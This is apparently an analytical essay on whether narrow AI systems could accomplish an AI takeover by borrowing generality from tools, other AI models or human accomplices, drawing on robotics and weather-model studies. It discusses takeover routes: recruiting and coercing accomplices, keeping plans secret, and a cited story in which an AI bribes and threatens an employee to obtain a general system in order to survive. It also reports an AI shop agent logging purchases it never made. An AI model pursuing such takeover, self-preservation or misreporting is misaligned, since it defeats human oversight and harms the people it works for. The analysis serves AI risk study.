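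The model could use what it had learned about storms elsewhere, as long as they worked in the same way. Large storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, and the training data still contained plenty of them, but they didn't help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat that moist air releases as it rises, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs.

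In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, nearly twice the highest figure for that area in the training data of the AI weather models GraphCast and AIFS. Both models still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. They trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no such storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

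A narrow system that has learned from events around the world could get past some obstacles that are unprecedented where they occur. For example, a persuasion system might handle a country's first banking panic because it had learned from panics in other countries. It would not have this advantage in a kind of crisis that had never happened anywhere, and an AI takeover might well cause one.

The cyclone experiment tested only one type of weather and one model, which takes less computation to train than its newer rivals. Current models are better at cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 storms. One, called FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the storms they could compare from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational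 tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a database of cyclones, and its forecasts of storm strength were more accurate than those of specialised regional models. Neither study removed strong storms from the training data, so neither shows that the newer models could forecast storms stronger than any they had learned from. The success with the extra database suggests that the remedy for missing examples is to add them to the training data.

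### Unvaried training or narrowness

All the versions of FourCastNet were equally narrow, since each one only forecast the weather, but whether a version could forecast a Category 5 storm depended on which storms were in its data. Conventional forecasting programs are just as narrow, and they calculate the weather from equations instead of learning from past storms. The European weather centre's program forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately. Since an equally narrow system can avoid this kind of failure, it would be odd to blame the failure on narrowness.

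If more varied examples from the same field would fix a failure without making the system any less narrow, the cause was unvaried training. If the only fix is to teach the system about another field, the cause was narrowness. The persuader that can't read a statute fails because it is narrow, since more conversations would help only if they taught it some law.

Judging by this test, much of the robots' brittleness came from a lack of variety in their training. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings in which the camera, lighting, background, wording, image quality and surrounding objects varied. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 per cent, although the system was no broader in scope than before.

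Singh and Kanjilal went further with RageVLA. It has only 0.21 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while π0.5 has over 3 billion. In their view, earlier policies failed because each task's 50 demonstrations had almost the same layout, so nothing in the data separated what an object was from where it stood. They therefore rearranged the demonstrations. For each stage of a task, such as grasping a bottle, they worked out where the gripper had been relative to the object, moved the object somewhere else, and moved the gripper's path with it:

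new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

If the gripper had come down from ten centimetres above the bottle, it did the same at the bottle's new position. Singh and Kanjilal replayed every new recording in the simulator and kept it only if the robot completed the task. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction. They produced about 133,000 recordings from 6,500 human demonstrations.

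RageVLA averaged 55 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, while six earlier policies averaged between 0 and 11 per cent. When the target object was moved 28 centimetres in one direction, RageVLA succeeded 87 per cent of the time and π0.5 about 11 per cent. On the ordinary LIBERO tests, RageVLA scored 96 per cent, slightly below the best score.

The advantage is smaller than the averages suggest. When re-run with the corrected instructions, π0.5 scored 26 per cent on changed tasks and 27 per cent on moved objects, so RageVLA is roughly twice as good rather than five times. All the tests were in simulation, with a single training run. RageVLA also receives an unusual input, a list of the objects in view and their positions, and Singh and Kanjilal did not test the effects of the list and the varied data separately. The list clearly matters, because success on one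 group of tasks fell from 97 to 22 per cent when they gave each object the position of another and left the camera images unchanged.

The design of a policy can therefore make it brittle even when its data stay the same. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, demonstrated this on a real robot. In one trial, policies learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, and then received an instruction to rotate the banana. π0.5 usually went to the banana and moved it backwards. Over four trials of this kind, it scored 96 per cent on the pairings it had learned and 38 per cent on the swapped ones, and a third of the marks were for choosing the right object. A much smaller policy, which learned from the same demonstrations but processed the object's location separately from the name of the skill,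 scored 92 per cent on the swapped pairings. (Adding a general model to a robot is another possible repair, which the next section discusses.)

### Changes that nobody thought to vary

Each of these repairs worked mainly on the changes its designers had in mind. The extra recordings that greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT's handling of a moved camera included no changes to the arm's starting pose, and success with a different starting pose rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. Even the camera result is a little inflated, because the camera angles in the new recordings were only about five degrees from those in the test.

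RageVLA has a similar gap. Singh and Kanjilal never varied the colours or textures of objects. When these changed in the longest tasks, RageVLA succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for π0.5. The small policy that could rotate a banana had learned from a fixed camera. In a simulated test, moving the camera cut its success from 89 to 10 per cent, even though the researchers had given it the objects' true outlines. π0.5, which had trained on far more varied robot data, fell only to 72 per cent after the same kind of change.

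People can sometimes invent examples that are missing from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting weather in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona (2022), so that the storm turned towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and became considerably deeper than Sandy. They suggest using such storms as training data, but they already knew which kind of storm they wanted to create.

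This qualifies the third premise. Narrow systems often fail outside their training, but a developer can extend what the training covers without making the system general. In the earlier example with twenty obstacles, if varied training brought eight of the ten unfamiliar ones inside the system's domain, the chance of getting past all twenty would rise from about one in 1,700 to about one in ten. The training would not help with the remaining two, which are the only obstacles that would still count as unforeseen.

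Much then depends on who chooses the variations used in training. A company training a persuader would presumably vary the customers, languages and moods, because that makes a better product. It would have little reason to include a data centre that loses power or a parliament that bans the system from contacting officials. Someone preparing a takeover could add such cases, but they would need to know a lot about how takeovers go wrong, and a system that knows only persuasion would struggle to identify the cases itself.

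## Tools and other AI systems as a source of the missing generality

No training covers every obstacle, but a narrow system might get help with one it can't handle. The fourth premise is that no such help would make up for what the system lacks. Help could come from people, which the next section discusses, or from machines. The narrow system might use tools, or somebody might combine several narrow systems so that each fills gaps in the others. The narrow system might also get hold of a general system or help to build one.

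Simple tools are of limited use. Suppose the persuader can search a legal database, and parliament bans automated systems from contacting officials. The database contains the explanation, but the persuader detects only that ministers have stopped replying. It has to identify a legal cause as a possibility before it will search for one. So it needs help diagnosing the problem, which robotics researchers have tried giving a narrow system.

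### A general adviser for a robot arm

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHarness*, froze robot policies of the kind that fail on LIBERO-PRO when objects move, and added a general model that edits each policy's visual and text inputs. This is a clean test of whether a general model can supply the generality that a narrow system lacks, because any improvement has to come from outside the frozen policies.

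The first component is a memory of past attempts, which stores successes and failures separately. Each entry holds the instruction, some pictures, a list of the objects in the scene and, if the attempt failed, a diagnosis. When a new task arrives, the software turns the camera image and instruction into a list of numbers and retrieves the past attempts with the most similar numbers.

The adviser is Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model that handles both images and text. It compares the new scene with the retrieved attempts, works out what is likely to go wrong, and chooses from five tools:

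- One recolours the target object in the camera image so that it stands out.
- Another paints over irrelevant objects.
- A third rewrites the instruction, turning something like "Umm...get that red squeezy thing" into a standard command to pick up one object and place it somewhere.
- A fourth splits a long job into short ones, with a reset after each.
- The last moves the arm back to an earlier point and tries again.

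After each task, the adviser diagnoses what happened, stores the result and corrects its diagnoses of similar attempts.

The policy still controls every movement of the arm, but the adviser changes the problem until it resembles one the policy can already handle. Something similar could work for the persuader, since a general adviser could turn a power cut into the task of persuading a hosting company to rent out servers.

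With the adviser, the success rate of the policy π0.5 rose from 2.33 to 57.2 per cent on six tasks with moved objects, and from 0.86 to 55.2 per cent on fourteen changed tasks. Success on individual changed tasks ranged from 12 to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues had filled the memory by running policies on ordinary tasks, so it held no examples of the changes in the test. But they had designed the five tools around common failures of such policies.

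The real gains are probably smaller. In the leaderboard figures that Singh and Kanjilal reproduce, π0.5 succeeds 17 to 20 per cent of the time when objects move in the two groups these tasks came from, so the six chosen tasks seem to have been unusually hard for it. The benchmark fault they describe, in which a policy receives the old instruction, may also have lowered the score on changed tasks. If it did, the adviser added about 18 percentage points instead of 54, because the re-run with correct instructions suggests that π0.5 alone would succeed at roughly 38 per cent of this mix of changed tasks.

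The gains were also large on Li and colleagues' own tests, which don't depend on that fault. When the arm had to pick the right bowl out of five identical ones, π0.5 went from 1.7 to 76.9 per cent. On a cluttered table it went from 31.8 to 74.4 per cent. All this was in simulation, but it is fairly good evidence that a narrow system can become much more adaptable without learning anything.

RageVLA reached a similar score without a general model. But its developers had to produce a great many new recordings in advance, while the adviser needed about seven seconds per task.

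### A general model in charge of narrow tools

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use a general model to direct narrow components. A leading language model writes a program for each task, and the program controls a robot arm by calling components that recognise objects, suggest grasps and plan paths. The software records the inputs and result of every call, with pictures from before and after. The model reads this record, finds the fault, rewrites the program and runs it again. If small repairs keep failing, it writes several different programs and builds on the best ones. Repairs go into a library for later tasks once a second agent has reproduced their success.

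In one task, a robot had to fetch a radio from a table. It could see the radio but kept failing to drive up to it. The record showed that recognition was working but the path planner was returning errors, because the robot was aiming for a spot closer to the table than its collision rules allowed. The model rewrote the program to try other directions, and the robot got the radio. A system that only recognised objects could not have found this fault, because the fault was in a different component.

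Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded 72 per cent of the time on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects or changed goals. Without the detailed record and the search through alternative programs, it succeeded 14 per cent of the time. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE succeeded 99 per cent of the time across all 80 tasks.

Some of the solutions look like improvisation. One task was to put a book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a hand holding the book upright. The human demonstrator gripped the book by its top edge, tilted it and slid it in. None of the models found that method. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked 68 per cent of the time.

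However, most of these programs were tested on a type of change they had already practised on. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), ASPIRE developed a separate program for each task under each change, and debugged it on 15 practice layouts of the changed task before testing it on new ones. Singh and Kanjilal report that the two most successful models took roughly an hour and cost 12 to 18 dollars per task. When Opus 4.6 had to write programs for longer tasks with no practice, using only the library from earlier ones, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time. An earlier coding agent managed 4 per cent, so the library did help, but most of ASPIRE's reliability seems to come from being able to fail during practice, and the persuader can't practise on a parliamentary ban.

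ASPIRE also can't go beyond its components. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that if a task needs a kind of sensing or movement that no component offers, the model has to approximate it or ask humans to add it. The general model depends on the narrow tools too, because it can't move an arm without them.

### Combining specialists

Perhaps no general model is needed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a large enough collection of specialised AI services would amount to general intelligence. He called this *comprehensive AI services*, and wrote that the "C" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a simple example in which one service supplies a model of the world, another makes plans and a third makes decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very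 competent.

Human organisations already work like this. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, engineers and salespeople, and no employee could do all of their jobs. The obvious difficulty is getting each problem to the right specialist. Drexler suggests thinking of tasks as points in a space where similar tasks are close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Software could represent a new task as a vector *q* and each service as a vector *k*, and then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity:

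similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs if the vectors have many dimensions. Online shops already match customers to products in this way, and Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest of more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. So passing a problem to a specialist may not take much intelligence.

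The system still has to describe the problem correctly. If the persuader reports that ministers have become less receptive to it, the closest match is a service that repairs relationships. It would reach the legal service only if its description suggested a legal problem.

Some tasks will fall into gaps between the tiles. To cover them, Drexler proposes a second layer of services that build new services, and beneath it a third layer that does AI research. In slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he summarized the idea as "Automated service development is general intelligence". These deeper layers can handle a wider range of tasks, but they are slower because they have to collect data and train models. They therefore help least with new and urgent obstacles, which matter most to the objection.

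The more recent *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes using a small language model as the "executive control center" for a group of specialist models. If a company's deliveries are late, for example, a logistics model identifies the affected shipments and a legal model works out who is liable. The company can add a customs model later without retraining the others. With access to specialist models like these, the persuader could probably deal with both the storm and the ban.

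A combination of narrow systems could therefore be broad enough for a takeover, even if none of its parts were. It would also need something that kept pursuing the takeover for months. Drexler says that a set of services, however well integrated, need not behave like a single agent, which he regards as a safety advantage. But he also says that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people need to study how agent-like behaviour could arise when services interact. In our example, the persuader already has a goal and a plan, and the services offer the breadth it lacks.

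### Building a general system

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested another way for a system to gain breadth. If it can improve its own intelligence, he wrote, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the example of an AI that uses its strength in AI research to build the social skills it lacks. The chapter lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Improving intelligence matters most for the fourth premise because a system can use it to gain the other five.

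This seems right, though limited. Drexler gives it some support by describing AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, none of which needs universal competence. A fairly narrow system might do enough of these tasks to produce a broad one. It wouldn't have to identify the abilities it lacked, since it could build a more capable system to do that.

Gaining generality this way takes time, so it would not help a system during a power cut. The system would have to do it beforehand, as in Bostrom's scenario, where the AI first becomes superintelligent, then prepares in secret, and only then acts openly. By the time it meets serious resistance, it is a general agent. The scenario is therefore consistent with the objection's conclusion that only a general agent can take over, even though it begins with a narrower system.

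Commenters in the reading group discussed a version with money in place of research skill. One imagined a system that could only buy and sell shares, but did it well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Its owners could then pay for research into more general AI. Another commenter replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant. That would be the kind of unforeseen obstacle the objection describes, and a system that could only trade would be unable to get around it.

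A narrow system that builds or obtains a general one also has to get the general system to pursue the narrow system's goals. People find it hard to give advanced AI systems the right goals, and a narrow system has no obvious advantage at this. The general system might take over for its own purposes. That would still be an AI takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition, but the narrow system's plan would have failed.

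### The social media AI

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which a narrow system gets hold of a general one. They offer it as one of several ways AI could lead to almost everyone's death, and don't claim it is inevitable.

In the story, people regard general AI as dangerous and let it affect only those who have agreed to deal with it. They let narrow AI act freely because they wrongly think it has no goals of its own. Many narrow systems learned by imitating people and picked up something like a desire to survive. One of them, which produces entertainment for a social media company, realises that people could switch it off or a disaster could cut its power, and decides that it needs more skills. It uses a bribe and an implied threat to get an employee of another company to hand over a copy of a general system.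 It then asks this system to take over the internet and give it general intelligence too, and the general system agrees.

The general system supplies a great deal in this story, but only after the narrow one has shown a wide range of abilities. The social media AI has already understood how its survival depends on human decisions and electricity. It has noticed which abilities it lacks, found out who has them, chosen an employee who is likely to give in, and made a plan that involves several organisations. It has also got robots from another company by emailing a request, and it writes the code that starts the copied system. We would consider a person who did all this resourceful in many areas besides entertainment. Narrow systems behave more like the robot policy that kept reaching for a missing bottle.

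Critch and Tsimerman might reply that a system trained on human conversation would naturally pick up such abilities. This is plausible, and it would explain why a superb persuader might be hard to keep narrow. But then the system was fairly general before it obtained any tools or other AI systems, and the story is mainly about people misjudging it. Critch and Tsimerman more or less allow for this when they write that the line between narrow and general AI is "always a judgement call". In their story, some companies pass off general systems as narrow ones to avoid scrutiny.

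### Noticing, finding and judging

The story illustrates a general reply to the idea of borrowed generality. To borrow an ability, a system has to notice that it lacks the ability, find a source, and judge whether the answers are any good. If these steps take broad competence, the system needs generality in order to borrow it. If it borrows the competence for these steps too, the same problem recurs, which starts a regress.

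The earlier example had twenty obstacles, ten of them outside the system's domain. With a 95 per cent chance of getting past each familiar obstacle and a 50 per cent chance for each unfamiliar one, the system had about one chance in 1,700 of getting past them all. Help from tools or other AI systems with the unfamiliar obstacles can improve those odds enormously, but only if the system is very good at getting that help. Suppose the help always works if the system notices the problem, finds the right source and judges the answer correctly. If the system is 90 per cent reliable at each step, it gets past an unfamiliar obstacle 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and has about one chance in 39 of getting past all twenty. If it is 99 per cent reliable at each step, its chance of getting past all twenty is about 44 per cent.

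Narrow systems are weak at noticing unforeseen obstacles, as KataGo and the weather model showed. A simple way around this is to ask for help every time. RoboHarness consults its adviser before each task, even when the policy would have coped alone. Simple monitors would be enough for some other problems, such as a power cut at a data centre, but they would not detect a new law.

Finding a source may also be fairly easy. Drexler's matching method finds one automatically if the problem is described well enough, and a system connected to one broad model doesn't need to choose between sources.

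Judging the answers is harder, as one of the RoboHarness experiments shows. Li and colleagues removed the memory of past attempts and left the general adviser to rely on its own reasoning. The arm then succeeded 19.2 per cent of the time on a version of the cluttered-table test. The policy had managed 31.8 per cent on a closely related test with no adviser, so the advice may have done more harm than good. With the full memory, the success rate was 60.1 per cent. In the example they give, the adviser without the memory highlighted the target bowl but decided nothing in the scene was distracting. With the memory, it recalled that similar bowls had caused failures and erased all four of them from the image. The policy had no way to reject bad advice and acted on whatever image it received.

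So a general adviser isn't enough without some knowledge of how the particular system fails. RoboHarness got this knowledge from a record of results. ASPIRE got it by running each program and checking whether the task was done. Results can replace judgement whenever trials are easy to run and success is easy to see. On a real robot, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to solve a Rubik's Cube in its first attempt, which lasted about 51 minutes, then solved it in the next two. Its average time per completed turn of the cube fell from 17 minutes to 3, although a person had to scramble the cube and reset the scene between attempts. The persuader can check whether its servers are running again, but it may not find out that it was given bad legal advice until the police arrive.

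The regress therefore doesn't rule out borrowing, because it ends once somebody sets up a reliable source of help and a habit of consulting it. In RoboHarness and ASPIRE, a team of engineers did this. No robot policy detected that it was failing and initiated a call to a language model on its own. These experiments are good evidence that borrowed generality works once people have arranged it, but they tell us almost nothing about whether a narrow system could arrange it alone.

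### Which part does the steering

The other reply is that a narrow system with a general model attached is no longer narrow. Whether this is fair depends on what each part does.

| | RoboHarness | ASPIRE | Social media AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | People | People | Narrow system |
| Arranges the help | Engineers | Engineers | Narrow system |
| Works out what is wrong | General model | General model | Narrow system |
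| Chooses the response | Mostly the general model | General model | Both |
| Carries it out | Narrow policy | Narrow tools | Mostly the general system |

Lu and colleagues tested twelve language models with the same narrow components. On ten tasks with moved objects, success ranged from 15 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to 99 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. The adaptability clearly came from the general model, so it would be odd to describe ASPIRE as a narrow system that had learned to improvise. RoboHarness is a more mixed case. Its adviser decides what the arm sees and how to divide up the work, but the policy makes every movement, and Li and colleagues didn't report results with a different adviser.

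The parts that matter for a takeover are those that decide what to do after something goes wrong. If a general model makes those decisions, then a general agent is attempting the takeover, and the objection's conclusion is literally true. The same goes for Drexler's services if they are broad enough as a group and work towards one goal. The only clear counterexample would be a narrow system that kept control of the plan and used other systems only for particular jobs. It would need some breadth of its own to understand their answers well enough to combine them, though perhaps much less than a general agent has.

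If a narrow system can get the missing generality from other systems, knowing that it is narrow is not enough to rule it out as a threat. We also have to know which other systems it can reach. RoboHarness made a policy far more adaptable without changing its parameters, so tests of the policy alone would not have shown what the two could do together. Aguirre's lighter rules for narrow systems would therefore have to account for a system's connections, which operators can change after testing.

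General models are also easy to get, since the two that did best in ASPIRE cost less than 20 dollars per task. The companies that sell them can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, and a model might refuse to help once the plan became clear. Critch and Tsimerman's story leaves this out, since their general system does as it is told. A company can't cut off access to a model whose weights are public, because anybody with enough hardware can run a copy. The best such model in Lu and colleagues' comparison, Kimi K3, succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the ten tasks, compared with 99 per cent for Opus 5.5. At those rates, a system that relied on one of these models for ten problems in a row would solve them all about 8 per cent of the time with Kimi K3 and about 90 per cent of the time with Opus 5.5.

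## Human accomplices as a source of the missing generality

A narrow system could also get help from people, which is the obvious thing for the persuader to try. After the storm it can telephone an electrician, and after parliament passes the ban it can ask a lawyer what the statute still allows. These people have an adult's general competence as well as their professional skills. An electrician who finds the building flooded will mention it, even if nobody asked her about water. The second half of the fourth premise, that human helpers can't make up for what a narrow system lacks, therefore seems to be the weakest part of the objection.

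### Four kinds of accomplice

Accomplices differ in how much they know and why they help. Unwitting accomplices, such as the electrician, don't realise there is a plan. Paid accomplices know or suspect that something is wrong and do the work for the money. Coerced accomplices help because they fear what will happen if they refuse. Committed accomplices want the plan, or what they believe is the plan, to succeed.

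An AI system might need four things from human accomplices. It has no body, so somebody has to carry boxes and open doors. It has no legal standing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system grants legal personhood to an AI agent that hires people, so a human or a company has to stand behind the contract. The system may lack local knowledge, such as which civil servant really makes a decision. And it may need judgement when a plan fails, which the objection says a narrow system lacks.

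| Accomplice | Bodies | Legal standing | Local knowledge | Judgement when plans fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Yes | Yes | If asked the right question | Only about their own job |
| Paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | As long as it pays |
| Coerced | Yes | Yes | As little as possible | Hardly ever |
| Committed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as they see fit |

Almost anyone can do physical tasks or sign documents for a narrow AI system. Judgement about the whole plan is harder to get, because the helper has to know the plan. The electrician can use all her skill on the power supply, but she can't warn that a bill now in committee will wreck the persuasion system's work in parliament, because she has never heard of that work. Telling a helper enough to rescue the plan also gives them enough information to report it.

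Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 1 per cent chance each month of leaving or talking. The plan then has about a 55 per cent chance of staying secret for a year with five such people, and about a 9 per cent chance with twenty. A good persuader would presumably do better with committed helpers, and worse with coerced ones, who have a reason to talk as soon as they feel safe.

### Karnofsky's human allies

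*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, describes how AI systems might recruit people. Karnofsky argues that because people can switch off the systems' servers, the systems need property of their own to be safe. They could get it through human allies, whom they might win over with deception, threats, or honest promises that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its friends well. The allies would rent the servers and acquire the property. Because all of it would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect.

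In this account, people supply bodies and legal standing, not generality, which Karnofsky's AI systems already have. He assumes a great many systems, each able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. In his example, training the system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

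Parts of Karnofsky's story stop working if the persuader replaces these AI systems. The systems give their human allies inventions and instructions for making money, which the persuader can't provide. It might talk rich people into donating, but someone else would have to decide what to buy and what to do when the police became suspicious.

The objection is about systems that depend on people for judgement. The account shows that a general agent would also need accomplices, at least until robots could do the physical work, so depending on people for physical tasks and signatures is not evidence that a system is narrow.

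### AI agents that hire people

In 2026, AI agents began hiring people for ordinary jobs. One well-documented case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, leased the premises, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes.

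People provided the legal standing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the law required a human notary.

Luna was much worse at directing its staff than at hiring them. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did not retrieve it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Even then, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismiss the worker only after further prompting. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the firing as an early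 glimpse of life under an AI boss. But Luna doesn't seem to have been very demanding, since an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

A smaller incident in June bears more directly on improvisation. Two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors received two mugs, both broken, after about two weeks of emails. The employee had the general intelligence to make the sale, as any shop assistant would, but lacked permission to use it. Human helpers can cope with surprises only if the system lets them act without it, especially during a power cut.

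Helpers with that much freedom can use it for their own purposes. At an earlier shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, mischievous employees goaded the AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A newer agent, which Fortune journalists tested in 2026, was less gullible and rejected a request that came with a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and that it recorded purchases it hadn't made. A takeover with many accomplices would produce many simultaneous requests for instructions.

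RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on one day that month. About a third had come through channels meant for software. That figure may understate the share of automated posts, because a program that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a person. It may also overstate the share from AI agents, because a human could have been behind any of the posts. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every post from the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whom they were working for. Anyone who helped carry out an AI system's plan through such a site would probably do so unwittingly.

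People were willing to do the work. The 303 tasks, with a median price of $25 per worker, attracted 50,953 applications, and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. There is much less evidence that the work got done. Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of these listed no workers. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

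These cases suggest that an AI system can find willing people quite easily but will struggle to manage them. They are weak evidence about narrow systems, since Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model. A system that could only persuade people might be better at interviews but would probably be worse at running a shop. Luna's staff also had a harmless job with a human company behind it, and nobody knows how many would have stayed if they had found out the shop was a front for something else.

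### When a person does the planning

If AI systems are poor at directing people, people could direct the AI systems instead. Carlsmith is most concerned about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion (advanced capability). They can make and carry out plans using a model of the world (agentic planning), and that model is fairly accurate about what it would mean to gain or lose power (strategic awareness).

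One response to Carlsmith is that a catastrophe might require all three properties, but the AI system might not need to have them all, because a person could supply the planning and the awareness. The response adapts Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the system is superb at production but can't plan strategically. An ambitious person makes the plan and the strategic decisions, and uses the system to gain power. Everyone else still ends up permanently powerless or dead.

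In a more realistic version, a state intelligence agency has a system that is very good at carrying out operations but never chooses an objective. The agency's staff decide when to act, when to wait and how to respond to countermeasures. Stuxnet, the program that the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small historical example, because people spent years planning the sabotage that the program carried out.

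One objection is that the person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the new scenario only confirms his view. Defenders reply that the combination behaves differently from a single AI agent. The person and the system must coordinate, which leaves a trail of messages, payments and decisions that investigators can look for, whereas a lone agent can keep its plans to itself. Human attention also limits how many AI systems one person can direct.

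The defenders are probably right that the two threats call for different safeguards, but their replies also describe two handicaps of a narrow system that relies on human planning. The trail may not be much of a handicap, because every large company leaves a similar one. Limited human attention is more serious. Suppose a thousand copies of a system each meet one unforeseen obstacle a week, and a person can deal with ten a day. Keeping up would take about fifteen people, who would all need to know a good deal about the plan. If each had the 1 per cent monthly chance of leaving or talking assumed earlier, the plan would have about a 16 per cent chance of staying secret for a year.

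Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show what human planners can add to a very narrow system. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the worm from locking devices. The worm had no way to recognise what had happened or get round it.

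Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was harder to stop because its creators kept revising it. Infected computers looked for new instructions at certain internet addresses, so defenders started registering those addresses first. CircleID (2009) explains that this meant registering 500 addresses a day, at a cost of thousands of dollars, and quickly became unworkable. In January 2009, security companies and domain registrars formed a working group to share the job. Conficker's creators responded too, and *Conficker Summary and Review*, from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, records that later versions changed how infected computers looked for instructions.

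The effort to contain Conficker lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN's longer 2010 review, and neither side won outright. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered its biggest success to be preventing Conficker's author from gaining control of the infected computers, and its biggest failure to be its inability to clean them.

The people who wrote Conficker gave it an ability to adapt that WannaCry lacked on the evening it needed one. But the defenders adapted too, and they had far more people to call on. The comparison is also limited because neither worm recruited anyone. People wrote both worms and used them for human purposes, so it would be strange to say that Conficker itself was attempting anything.

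### Whose takeover it would be

An AI system with human planners raises the same difficulty. If people decide what to do whenever the plan goes wrong, they are the ones taking over, using the AI system as a weapon. Clarke and Martin's definition requires AI systems to make the most consequential decisions, and here people make them. If the AI system makes those decisions itself, it has to recruit suitable people, give them sensible instructions and keep them loyal for months or years. A system with enough social and strategic skill to do this already seems fairly general.

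This is a strong argument, but controlling people doesn't always require understanding their work. A king who knows nothing about artillery can still rule through his generals, as long as he can appoint and dismiss them. The persuader might do something similar by winning over one very capable organiser, who comes to share its goals. She could notice the ban, hire a lawyer and judge his advice. The persuader would only have to keep her convinced, which is what it does best, and would never need to learn what a statute is.

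We can tell whether the organiser or the persuader is in charge by asking what would happen if they disagreed. Suppose the organiser decides that controlling one country is enough. If the persuader can always change her mind, its goal determines the outcome, even though she makes all the practical decisions. If she can ignore it and carry on with her own plan, she is in charge of the takeover.

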